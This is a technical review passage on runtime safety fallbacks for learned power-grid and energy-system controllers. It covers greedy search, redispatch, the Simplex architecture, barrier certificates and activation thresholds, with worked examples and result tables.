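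This approach requires few power flow calculations, and an engineer can see why an action ranked high. But it works only if the remedy lies along the local paths that the system identifies. Switching in one place can change flows in a distant part of the grid, so some good actions will never be simulated.

In Lehna and colleagues' tests, the expert system scored an average of 26.45 over 30 seeds, compared with 38.44 for a plain greedy search through 208 prepared actions. Using engineering knowledge to decide where to look worked less well here than simulating every action on a well-chosen list. A different expert system came second in one track of the 2020 competition, but it was more like greedy search because it simulated a list of about 200 topology actions.

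### Greedy search by simulation

Greedy search takes the action with the lowest predicted loading and makes no assumption about where the remedy lies. It works only if its set of actions contains a remedy and the forecast is roughly right. Because it looks only one step ahead, it misses actions that help only when combined with another.

Van der Sar and colleagues compared greedy search with their learned agents on the 14-substation grid. The "combined" agent in the table uses the settings that did best in separate experiments. Decision times cover only the steps on which an agent was active.

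| Agent | Steps survived, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | 0.06 ms |
| PPO, standard settings | 87.3% | 5.7% | 2 ms |
| PPO, combined settings | 96.9% | 8.6% | 3–4 ms |
| Greedy, 9 actions | 52.1% | 9.9% | 31 ms |
| Greedy, 133 actions | 100% | 9.0% | 370 ms |

Without an opponent, greedy search with 133 actions completed every episode. The best variant of the combined agent, which used a fuller description of the grid, survived 98.7% of the steps. With an opponent, greedy search again did better, but no agent lasted three days on average.

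Nine actions, which earlier researchers had chosen with expert knowledge, were far too few for ordinary operation, and greedy search completed only 19% of episodes with them. Against the opponent, the same nine actions did slightly better than the full set. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that these actions are more robust to line outages. A greedy search with a larger set has more chances to pick an action that looks best over the next five minutes but turns out badly after the next attack.

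### What the learned agent adds

If greedy search does better than the learned agent, a designer might drop the agent and keep the fallback, as some competitors have done. The team that came second in 2022 combined a brute-force search over 314 topology actions with optimised redispatch. It had also tried RL agents, but they did no better. The third-placed team used no learning either. Whenever the grid was in danger, its agent drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch and chose the one that most reduced the highest loading.

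The usual reason for using a PPO agent instead of greedy search is speed. The agent decides in about 2 milliseconds, nearly 200 times faster than greedy search with 133 actions. Both are fast enough for the 14-substation grid, but greedy search takes about 2.8 milliseconds per action. At that rate, searching the 66,918 topology actions on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes, and longer in reality because each power flow on that grid would be slower. In practice, designers therefore search a shortened list.

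Lehna and colleagues made the fairest comparison on that grid by giving both types of agent the same 508 actions and the same reversion rule. The learned agent scored 49.12 and the rule-based agent 48.90, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.85). The learned agent was faster because it ranked all the actions together and stopped at the first suitable one, while the rule-based agent worked through its sets in a fixed order. They concluded that success depended mostly on having the right set of actions. The original team's agents had differed more on the competition's data, where the learned agent scored 52.42 and its rule-based teacher 44.69. But that learned agent did poorly under all 30 seeds when Lehna and colleagues ran it on a later version of Grid2Op.

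These results don't settle whether a learned agent is worth having in a shielded design. Van der Sar and colleagues' PPO agents choose substation actions without simulating them, while the search they are compared with checks every action. A shielded design combines a learned agent with such checks, and both de Jong and colleagues' combined agents and Hassouna and colleagues' soft-label agent did better than greedy search alone.

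### Optimised redispatch

Sometimes no topology action is good enough, and the grid needs a change in generation. Redispatch involves quantities, so a solver can calculate the smallest or cheapest change that meets every limit. In the three-line network, let x be the number of megawatts shifted from plant B to plant A. A third of each megawatt shifted comes off line B–C, a third goes onto A–C and two thirds onto A–B. The limits then require:

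- Line B–C: 110 − x/3 ≤ 100
- Line A–C: 130 + x/3 ≤ 200
- Line A–B: 20 + 2x/3 ≤ 100

The smallest shift that satisfies all three is 30 MW. A real grid has many more generators and lines, and each generator has its own price, but the calculation has the same form. Grid2Op's baseline for this calculation, OptimCVXPY, changes only continuous quantities such as generator output and never switches anything. It uses convex optimisation, which covers problems whose best solution a solver can find reliably.

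This fallback assumes that generators can respond in time. If plant A could add only 20 MW in the next five minutes, B–C would stay at 1.03 and no shift would satisfy the first limit. A solver with strict limits would then return no answer. A designer can avoid this by letting the solver exceed a limit at a high penalty, so that it returns the best shift available. The solver's speed and reliability also come from simplifying the physics, so its answer needs a full power flow check before it is executed.

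Because switching is much cheaper than redispatch, competition winners usually try a topology agent first and use redispatch as a fallback. The 2022 winning agent turns to redispatch only if topology actions fail. If neither works alone, it combines them by recalculating the redispatch for each of its five best topology actions. Both leading teams in 2023 combined a learned topology agent with OptimCVXPY, and one team favoured actions that did not limit renewable generation.

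The winner of the 2021 competition had the longest sequence of fallbacks. If a single topology action could not clear an overload, the agent tried several in succession, and if these failed, it tried redispatch. If the grid was still about to fail in the next step, the agent simulated disconnecting lines. When it could not solve the problem, it could also raise an alarm, which passes the problem to a human operator. That year's rules rewarded alarms that came in good time before a blackout and named the right part of the grid.

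### Handing over to a conventional controller

Local grids and buildings often have a working controller before anyone adds a learned one, so the natural fallback is to return control to it. In microgrids, the existing controller often uses droop control, in which each generator adjusts its output based on local measurements. *Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) describes a supervisor for groups of households that share energy. The supervisor checks every action against safety limits and replaces unsafe ones with rule-based control or values set by the operator. These replacements prioritize stability and comfort over cost.

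A conventional controller can also be an optimiser. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses one as the fallback for distribution networks, the lower-voltage grids that deliver power to customers. It solves an optimal power flow problem, which means finding the best operating settings within the network's limits. The agent estimates how uncertain it is about its action in the current state, and the optimiser takes over when that uncertainty reaches a threshold, rather than when an action fails a simulation. The designers set the threshold on a sample of critical states so that the fallback covers a chosen share of them. This can help in unfamiliar conditions, where the agent is least reliable. However, the optimiser solves for only one period at a time, so it may drain a battery that the network will need an hour later.

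*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) notes that simple rule-based control is not necessarily safe. A fallback should therefore go through the same check as the action it replaces. In the paper's test home, the fallback let the battery run in its standard self-consumption mode, which stores surplus solar power for later use in the house. The fallback also needed a charging rate for the electric car. Charging at full power could have overloaded the grid connection and tripped the main circuit breaker, so the researchers ran the safety check a second time to find the highest charging power that the connection could take.

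### SafeFallback

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) provides a clear test of a rule-based controller in this role. It applies a method called SafeFallback to a simulated site that needs both heat and electricity. The site has a gas boiler, a heat pump, a gas-fired combined heat and power (CHP) unit, wind and solar power, a battery and a hot-water store. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets the output of the controllable equipment.

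The site can always buy electricity from the grid, so the check concerns only heat. It accepts an action if

|heat from boiler, heat pump, CHP unit and store − heat demand| ≤ tolerance

with a tolerance of 15% of demand. The check needs no power flow, but it must predict how much heat each setting will produce. The researchers trained a model on past data to do this.

If an action fails, a priority rule sets the CHP unit and the boiler as follows:

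1. If demand is below 0.5 MW, the least the CHP unit can produce, the boiler supplies all the heat.
2. If demand is between 0.5 and 1.0 MW, the CHP unit supplies all of it.
3. If demand is higher, the CHP unit runs at its maximum of 1.0 MW and the boiler supplies the rest.

This rule needs no forecast or solver, but at some demands it passes the check only because of the tolerance. At a demand of 1.1 MW, it assigns 0.1 MW to the boiler, which cannot run below 0.2 MW. Leaving the boiler off or running it at its minimum would miss the demand by about 9%, which is within the tolerance.

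Ceusters and colleagues compared SafeFallback with GiveSafe, which has no separate fallback and requests new actions from the agent until one passes, and OptLayer, which is a form of projection. The score in the table combines energy cost and comfort. Higher scores are better, and the trained but unprotected agent is set at 100%. The heat imbalance is the mismatch between heat supply and demand.

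| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat imbalance before training | Heat imbalance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |

Before training, the agent's proposals are random and most of them fail the check, so SafeFallback's initial score of 94.6% comes mostly from the priority rule. An unprotected agent needed about two years and five months of simulated operation to match it. Training then added 8.3 percentage points to SafeFallback's score, a fair measure of what learning contributed beyond a rule only a few lines long. Some of that gain came from reducing comfort, as the heat imbalance grew from 7.0% to 10.1%. The reward lets the agent save money by supplying slightly too little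 heat, within the tolerance.

OptLayer finished slightly ahead, probably because projection keeps most of the agent's proposed action, while SafeFallback discards all of it. But SafeFallback performed much better at the start and does not solve an optimisation problem at every step. It might be a reasonable choice for a site that must run acceptably from the first day.

The protection covers only heat, and only within a tolerance that Ceusters and colleagues acknowledge is relatively high, although they describe it as a hard guarantee. It also depends on the accuracy of the predicted heat outputs. When they replaced the trained models of the heat pump and hot-water store with simple linear equations, the initial imbalance rose from 7.0% to 7.6% and the score fell by about 2%. They suggest allowing for such errors by setting a tighter tolerance in the check than the site needs.

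## Simplex switching and recoverable states

A fallback protects the grid only if it takes over while it can still keep the system within its limits. Control engineers have studied when to make that switch since the 1990s, mainly through the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented it in 1998 as a way to safely upgrade a running control system. Sha (2001) called the general principle "using simplicity to control complexity", meaning that a simple component engineers can verify guards a complex one they can't.

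Sorting a list is a simple example of the principle. A fast new sorting program may contain bugs, so a second program checks its output and, if the list is out of order, sorts it again by a slow method that engineers have proved correct. The final list is correct whatever the new program does. Control is harder because the harm from an action may appear many steps after the check.

A Simplex system has three components:

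- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- The decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller acts.

The parts of a Simplex system correspond to the learned agent, the fallback and the shield in a shielded grid controller. Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim of Simplex as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another, in a dissertation supervised by Sha.

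The advanced controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a system on F-16 fighters that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

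### Admissible and recoverable states

A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit at that moment. It is recoverable if the baseline controller could take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states are a proper subset of the admissible states.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car driving towards a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and suppose the brakes can slow the car by 1 m/s every second. Any state in which the car has not passed the wall (d ≥ 0) is admissible. Stopping takes v²/2 metres, so a state is recoverable by braking only if

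h = 2d − v² ≥ 0

At 4 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, the car needs 8 metres to stop, and h is 4. At 5 m/s and the same distance, it needs 12.5 metres, so a crash is certain even though the car has not hit anything yet.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the baseline controller. Suppose line B–C in the three-line network is at 0.98 and rising demand will soon overload it. The state is unrecoverable if the baseline controller does nothing, but it may be recoverable if the controller can open line A–B. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of all states from which at least one controller could keep the system safe, so no fallback can help from a state outside it.

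A better baseline controller can recover from more states, so the decision module can leave the advanced controller in charge for longer. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a method for designing baseline controllers that keep the system safe over the largest possible region and return it to normal promptly.

### The safety theorem

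The forward switching condition is the test that hands control from the advanced controller to the baseline controller. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, define what it must catch. Given a recoverable state and a proposed action, the condition must be true if either of the following is possible:

- the system reaches an unsafe state at any time during the next control period
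- the system is in an unrecoverable state at the end of that period

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the same two-part check for systems with several controllers. The second part is stricter because the decision module can next switch only at the end of the period, and the baseline controller must still be able to keep the system safe from that point.

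The theorem is that a system with such a condition stays safe forever if it starts in a recoverable state. The proof goes one step at a time. If the condition is false, the proposed action is safe throughout the period and leaves the system in a recoverable state, so the same argument applies to the next step. If the condition is true, the baseline controller takes over and can keep the system safe, because the current state is recoverable.

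This argument needs no assumption about the advanced controller, but it needs four things from the rest of the system:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The baseline controller really does keep the system safe from every state that the designers count as recoverable.
3. The switching condition catches both kinds of danger.
4. The model that predicts the reachable states covers everything the real system might do.

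*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses failures that violate the fourth premise. It keeps the usual test of whether the state is inside a safe region, but also monitors uncertainty about the system and can switch controllers based on that uncertainty.

A condition that switches earlier than necessary still satisfies the theorem, but it reduces performance and may make operators lose patience. On the F-16, designers did not count an intervention as a nuisance if it came within 1.5 seconds of the last moment when a recovery could succeed. They chose this figure after measuring when pilots felt a recovery should begin. One pilot thought a single false alarm would lead most pilots to turn the system off.

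The reverse switching condition returns control to the advanced controller. It is meant to stop the two controllers from alternating rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out equipment. It does not affect safety, because the forward condition still checks every action after the return. Damare and colleagues return control when the system seems likely to stay clear of the forward condition for at least m steps at its present rate of change. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the worst possible rate of change instead. This guarantees m steps without another switch, but may leave the baseline controller in control for longer than necessary.

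### Deriving the switching condition from a barrier certificate

To apply the theorem, a designer has to know which states are recoverable. Computing this set directly is difficult for a complicated system, so Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and never falls through zero while the baseline controller is in charge. The second property follows from the inequality

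dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. When h reaches zero, its rate of change cannot be negative, so h cannot go below zero. Every state with h > 0 is therefore recoverable. The car's h behaves in this way, since it stays constant under full braking.

The certificate covers only the baseline controller. An action u from the advanced controller may push h down, so the decision module has to predict its value at the end of the control period η. It uses a Taylor expansion, which estimates a future value from the present value and its rates of change:

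ĥ(x, u) = h + h′η + h″η²/2! + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Here h′, h″ and so on are the first, second and higher derivatives of h with respect to time under action u. Stopping after n terms leaves an error, whose size can be at most

λ(u) = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾| ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! over all admissible states

The decision module switches to the baseline controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or the state is within one step's movement of an operating limit

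The second part is necessary because the error bound covers only admissible states. The designers calculate in advance how far each variable could move in one period and tighten the operating limits by that amount. If the state starts within the tightened limits, it stays admissible throughout the period, so the bound holds.

In the car example, suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the advanced controller accelerates at 1 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. With one term of the expansion, h′ = −4v = −16, so the estimate is 4 − 1.6 = 2.40. The second derivative is always −4 at this acceleration, which gives λ = 0.02 and a lower bound of 2.38, so the decision module accepts the action. The bound is 0.72 at the second proposal and −0.98 at the third, where the negative value triggers the switch. The car is then 9.18 metres from the wall and needs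 8.82 metres to stop.

A check only for collisions in the next 0.1 seconds would have let the car accelerate for about another 1.8 seconds. By then it would be at the wall, travelling at 6 m/s.

The proof behind this condition has a small gap. Damare and colleagues treat ĥ − λ as a lower bound on h throughout each period, but they evaluate the expansion only at the end of the period. An action that took h below zero and back up within one period could pass the check. This is unlikely over a few milliseconds, and using the expansion's lowest value over the period would rule it out.

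The method's main advantage is speed. At every decision it only evaluates a polynomial, whereas an earlier version of Simplex with barrier certificates calculated the full set of reachable states. Most of the work happens in advance. Damare and colleagues found their certificates with an optimisation method that handles only polynomial equations, so they first had to rewrite the baseline controller's equations in that form.

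### The microgrid study

Damare and colleagues tested the design on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. They ran the tests on RTDS, a detailed simulator that the power industry uses to reproduce electrical behaviour in real time. The controller regulated the voltage of the inverter, the device that connects the solar panels to the microgrid. For safety, the main component of this voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts (465.6 to 494.4). The baseline was a droop controller, and the advanced controller was a neural network trained by RL on a million simulated steps. The decision module checked the network's output every 3.2 milliseconds.

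The first test measured how early the decision module switches. In place of the neural network, the researchers used a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs with only the solar panels and the main grid connected, the module switched after an average of 127.4 steps, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have passed the limit at 130.2 steps. The voltage at the switch averaged 492.1 volts, by which point it had made about 84% of the permitted rise. This is good evidence that the switching condition is not too cautious, at least for a steady drift in one direction.

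The second test ran the neural network and the droop controller from the same 100 initial states. The table compares how long each took to bring the voltage within 1 volt of its target, and how far the voltage strayed on average after that.

| Equipment | Settling time, neural network | Settling time, droop | Later deviation, neural network | Later deviation, droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
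| Solar and diesel, isolated | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, isolated | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The neural network settled about 30% faster and then held the voltage about four times as closely. The decision module never switched in these runs, so the protection did not reduce performance in ordinary operation. The network's training had penalised any action that would trigger a switch, which may help explain why none occurred.

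Since ordinary runs never triggered the fallback, the researchers searched for small disturbances to the network's input that would make it output a dangerous action. They found eight, six and five such cases from 100,000 starting states for each set of equipment. Simplex prevented the voltage violations that occurred in all of these cases when the network ran alone. The droop controller kept control for an average of seven or eight steps before handing it back when m was 2, and 16 to 19 steps when m was 4.

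The network also handled some changes that were not part of its training. When the researchers disconnected the diesel generator during a run, the voltage stayed within 1 volt of its target. A network trained on the solar panels alone still settled when they added the diesel generator, but its average deviation was 4.7 times as large as before.

The guarantee applies to the analytical model from which Damare and colleagues derived the certificate, but the tests ran on the more detailed simulator. They compared the two over 100 runs under the droop controller. The average difference in voltage was 0.04% for the first set of equipment, 0.07% for the second and 0.12% for the third. The third figure may be an error, because the difference they report in kilovolts works out at about 0.22%. Either value is smaller than the 0.46% gap between the average switching voltage and the limit. This is reassuring,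 but it doesn't prove that the guarantee holds on the simulator, because the switching condition includes no allowance for errors in the model. They leave noise and other uncertainty to future work.

Applying the method to switching actions on a transmission grid would be much harder. The researchers derived a separate certificate for each set of equipment, with 41 polynomial terms for the simplest and 92 for the largest. Each grid topology would also need its own certificate, and the 36-substation grid has 66,918 possible topology actions from a single state. A topology action is also a jump between modes of behaviour, which the method cannot yet handle. The battery, for example, had to stay in discharging mode for the whole run.

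### Checking a backup plan at run time

Designers can test whether states are recoverable as they arise instead of mapping every recoverable state in advance. Hobbs and colleagues call one such method a simulation-based Simplex filter. Its decision module simulates the proposed action for one step, then the baseline controller for N more steps. It accepts the action if every simulated state is admissible and the last one lies in a backup set, a small region where the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this could be all the states where it is standing still at a safe distance from the wall. A small backup set is much easier to find than the full recoverable region.

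Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under computer control), go further and allow a baseline controller that sometimes fails. Their decision module always holds a stored sequence of actions that it has already found to be safe. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
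2. The baseline controller adds further actions to make a complete plan, which begins with the proposal.
3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks that it is permanently safe. Every state along the way must be admissible, and the system must stay safe if the last action continues forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the decision module keeps the old one.
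5. The decision module executes the first action of the stored plan and removes it from the list.

The system is safe as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. This holds even if both controllers are wrong at every step, because they can then only fail to supply a new plan. If the model includes random disturbances, a single simulation is not enough, because the check has to cover every disturbance the model allows.

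A decision module could satisfy this theorem by rejecting everything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency, that gives conditions for the advanced controller to keep full control. Each of its actions must leave at least one permanently safe way to continue, the baseline controller must find such a way whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

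Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The baseline controller came from a neural-network collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, this system on its own let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the collision-avoidance system alone was again unsafe, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

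Black-Box Simplex also intervened less when there was little danger. With four aircraft, the original system turned them so early that they never came within 5,342 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft.

Each plan in these tests ended with the aircraft flying straight and moving apart, after which they could not collide. Other vehicles can stop at the roadside, land or fly in circles. A transmission grid has no comparable resting state, because it has to keep meeting demand that changes all day.

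### What a one-step grid check leaves open

Most grid shields in the Grid2Op studies simulate only the next step. The table compares the premises of the safety theorem with a one-step shield that falls back to doing nothing.

| Premise | One-step shield with doing nothing as fallback |
|---|---|
| The system starts in a recoverable state | Unknown |
| The baseline controller keeps it safe from there | No proof |
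| The action causes no unsafe state during the step | Tested on the forecast, for the end of the step only |
| The step ends in a recoverable state | Not tested |

A one-step check therefore shows that the next state is admissible, if the forecast is right, but not that it is recoverable. Doing nothing would count as a baseline controller only if the designer identified states in which the grid could carry all future flows without further action. In van der Sar and colleagues' tests, the passive agent never finished a four-week episode, so none of those starting states was recoverable by doing nothing for that long. Such long inaction matters because the theorem has to hold even if every later proposal the agent makes is bad.

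A variation on the three-line network shows how a grid can pass every check and still reach a dead end. The city now uses 180 MW. Plant A is a wind farm, and plant B makes up the difference as the wind falls. The rules impose a one-hour cooldown on any line that the agent switches. At the start, A produces 108 MW and B produces 72 MW, which puts line B–C at 0.84.

The agent proposes opening line A–B. The forecast loading on B–C at the next step is 0.80 if the agent opens the line and 0.87 if it does nothing. The shield accepts the action because 0.80 is below a limit of 1.0, below a target of 0.90 and lower than the loading from doing nothing. The table shows what follows.

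| Minutes after the proposal | Output of plant B | Loading on B–C with A–B open | Loading on B–C if A–B had stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 MW | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 88 MW | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 15 | 96 MW | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 104 MW | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 112 MW | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 112 MW | 1.12 | 0.97 |

At 5 and 10 minutes the agent proposes doing nothing, and the simulated loading for the next step is again below 1.0. At 15 minutes the forecast is 1.04, and the check fails for the first time. By then the shield has no workable replacement for the action. Closing A–B would solve the problem, but the line is in cooldown for another 45 minutes. Opening either of the other lines would cut off a plant and end the episode. Redispatch cannot help either, because the wind farm cannot produce more power. Line B–C trips at 30 minutes, after being overloaded for longer than the two steps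 allowed, and plant B is disconnected.

The first action was the mistake because, given the falling wind and the cooldown, it left the grid five minutes later in a state that was admissible but outside the viability kernel. No fallback could have saved the grid from there. A strict N-1 check would have rejected the action, but the grid would already have failed that check before the action, since B–C could not carry 180 MW alone if A–C went out.

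### Looking several steps ahead

A simulation-based Simplex filter would have avoided this dead end. It would have simulated opening A–B and then doing nothing for the rest of the half hour, and found the overload at the fourth step. It would then have rejected the action and left the line closed, and the loading would never have exceeded 0.97. The check takes six power flows, or about 5 milliseconds at the laptop rate of 1,150 per second. In Grid2Op, the check needs chained simulate calls or the forecast environment.

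The computation needed rises quickly when the fallback is more capable or the check includes possible line outages. The table gives upper limits for a six-step check on the 118-substation grid, which has 186 lines. The greedy fallback searches the soft-label agent's 2,030 actions at every step after the first. In the rows with an outage, the check covers the loss of any one line at any one of the six steps.

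| Fallback in the simulation | Outages | Power flows | Time at the laptop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | 6 | 5 ms |
| Do nothing | One line, at any step | 3,912 | 3.4 s |
| Greedy search | None | 10,151 | 9 s |
| Greedy search | One line, at any step | About 7.6 million | Nearly 2 hours |

Doing nothing takes little compute to simulate, but using it as the fallback makes a long check too strict. When demand rises in the morning, the grid may need some action within the hour whatever the agent does now. A shield that requires the grid to last an hour without intervention would then reject every proposal, including the good ones. With greedy search as the fallback, the shield would reject fewer actions because greedy search can recover from more states, but only the version without outages fits within a five-minute step on this laptop.

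Black-Box Simplex suggests an arrangement that needs less computation. The agent or a separate planner could supply one plan for the next half hour, and the shield would simulate only that plan, which takes six power flows without outages. If a later proposal had no safe continuation, the shield would carry out the next action in the stored plan. It would have to simulate the stored plan again whenever the forecast changed, because the plan might not be safe under the new forecast.

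Longer checks depend more on the forecast. Hobbs and colleagues note that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer. In the example, if the forecast had missed the drop in wind, the check would have passed the first action at any length of lookahead.

A finite simulation also needs to end in a safe state, because a grid that passes a half-hour check may still reach a dead end five minutes later. Grid2Op episodes usually last from one to a few weeks, so within the benchmark a check could avoid this problem by simulating to the end of the episode, but it would need a reliable forecast for the whole period. A designer could instead require the simulated path to end with low line loadings, in the reference topology, or in a state that passes an N-1 check. These conditions make a later dead end less likely, but nobody has proved that a grid that meets them is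 recoverable.

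## Thresholds that decide when the learned agent acts

A Simplex system leaves the advanced controller in charge until danger approaches. Most Grid2Op agents work the other way round. While every line is comfortably below its limit, the controller does nothing or follows simple rules. It consults the learned agent only when the highest line loading passes a set value, the activation threshold (ρ_act):

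- if ρmax > ρ_act, the learned agent proposes an action
- otherwise, the controller does nothing or applies a rule

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trace the threshold to a winner of the 2019 competition and write that every later competition solution has used one. Van der Sar and colleagues found thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 in the agents they surveyed, with a mean of 0.93 and a median of 0.95. Designers tend to set them higher on larger grids, with a mean of 0.90 for 14 substations and 0.96 for 118.

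Below the threshold, the rules mostly undo earlier changes to the grid. *RL2Grid* offers two rules, both with a threshold of 0.95. One does nothing, and the other returns the grid to its reference topology. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that also returns generators to their planned output after a redispatch.

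### Present and predicted loading

Most agents compare the threshold with the present line loading. Others simulate doing nothing for one step and compare the threshold with the resulting loading. The two tests can give different results when the loading is changing. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the present loading is 0.94 and the forecast for the next step is 1.01. Only the test on predicted loading activates the agent before the line becomes overloaded. If the loading is 0.96 and about to fall to 0.93, the test on present loading activates the agent unnecessarily.

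The predictive test requires one power flow calculation per step, which a shield already runs if it compares each proposal with doing nothing. But the test is only as good as the forecast, and neither version can predict an unplanned outage.

According to van der Sar and colleagues, both Zhou and colleagues' agent and the third-placed agent of 2022 use a threshold of 1.0. Both apply it to the predicted loading, so they can act one step before an overload occurs instead of waiting for it.

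A third option is to activate the agent when the grid fails an N-1 check. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), which describes the winning agent of that year's competition, mentions this as a possible extension. The agent could then prepare for a fault while every line was still lightly loaded. On a grid with 186 lines, the check would take 187 power flows per step, or about 0.16 seconds at the laptop rate used earlier. But in the three-line network, this trigger would keep the agent active all day, because no switching action can make that grid pass the check.

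### Why grid agents reverse Simplex

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | Simplex | Grid agent with an activation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | Advanced controller | Doing nothing, or simple rules |
| Near a limit | Trusted baseline controller | Learned agent |
| Main source of protection | A proof about the baseline controller | The quality of the agent's proposals and of any check on them |

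Simplex depends on a baseline controller that can rescue the system, but no controller has been proven to do this for a transmission grid. The simplest trusted option, doing nothing, works only while the grid is healthy. Designers therefore choose it in that state and leave the difficult cases to the agent.

The agent also has little to improve when the grid is healthy. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), an agent that never acted completed 297 of 1,000 week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid. Even in the scenarios that fail, most steps need no action.

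Needless actions can do harm. De Jong and colleagues set their threshold of 0.97 to prevent what they call hyperactive behaviour. Fuxjäger and colleagues expect real operators to skip topology actions that achieve little, to limit the number of switching operations. They also tested planned topology actions on days when wind output differed from the forecast. Over 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share left the grid much worse off than doing nothing would have. That risk may be worth taking to relieve an overload, but there is little reason to take it when no line is near its limit.

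The threshold also makes learning easier, because the agent does not have to discover that it should usually do nothing. Dogoulis and Cordy train their agent only on the steps when it acts. If k steps pass before the next such step, the action earns the discounted sum of the rewards over all of them:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁

An action that keeps the grid calm for three hours gets credit for the rewards at all 36 steps, though the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the time between decisions varies, this is a semi-Markov decision process.

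Skipping the calm steps can also help an agent plan. Zetto and colleagues' agent searches a tree of possible action sequences. Each node is a state with a loading above a threshold of 0.98, so the tree leaves out the quiet hours in between. With up to 250 simulations per step and a simple reward for survival, the agent survived an average of 98.43% of the steps in four-week episodes on a 14-substation grid.

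The drawback of the reversal is that the agent acts only when mistakes matter most. A poor action at a loading of 0.60 will probably leave time to correct it, but one at 0.99 may overload a line at the next step. The agent also has less time to act. If the loading rises by 0.02 per step, an agent with a threshold of 0.99 starts ten minutes later than one with 0.95.

The reversal also gives up the main advantage of Simplex, that safety does not depend on the advanced controller. A shield restores part of that protection. Above the threshold, searching other actions is a better fallback than doing nothing.

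### What happens when the agent waits longer

Van der Sar and colleagues tested four thresholds with their PPO agents on the 14-substation grid. Each agent used the same threshold when it ran as it had in training. Each figure in the table is an average over five training runs. The agents in the last column also trained against the opponent.

| Threshold | Episodes completed, no opponent | Steps survived, no opponent | Different substation actions used, no opponent | Steps survived, with opponent |
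|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 45.0% | 76.8 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 46.6% | 68.4% | 43.0 | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 78.6% | 87.3% | 27.8 | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 92.6% | 97.1% | 14.2 | 7.0% |

Waiting longer helped in both settings. This is surprising with an opponent, where preparing early for the next attack might seem better. But no agent completed an episode against the opponent, and the best lasted only about two days. At a threshold of 0.80, the agents did slightly worse than an agent that never acted, which survived 1.9% of steps.

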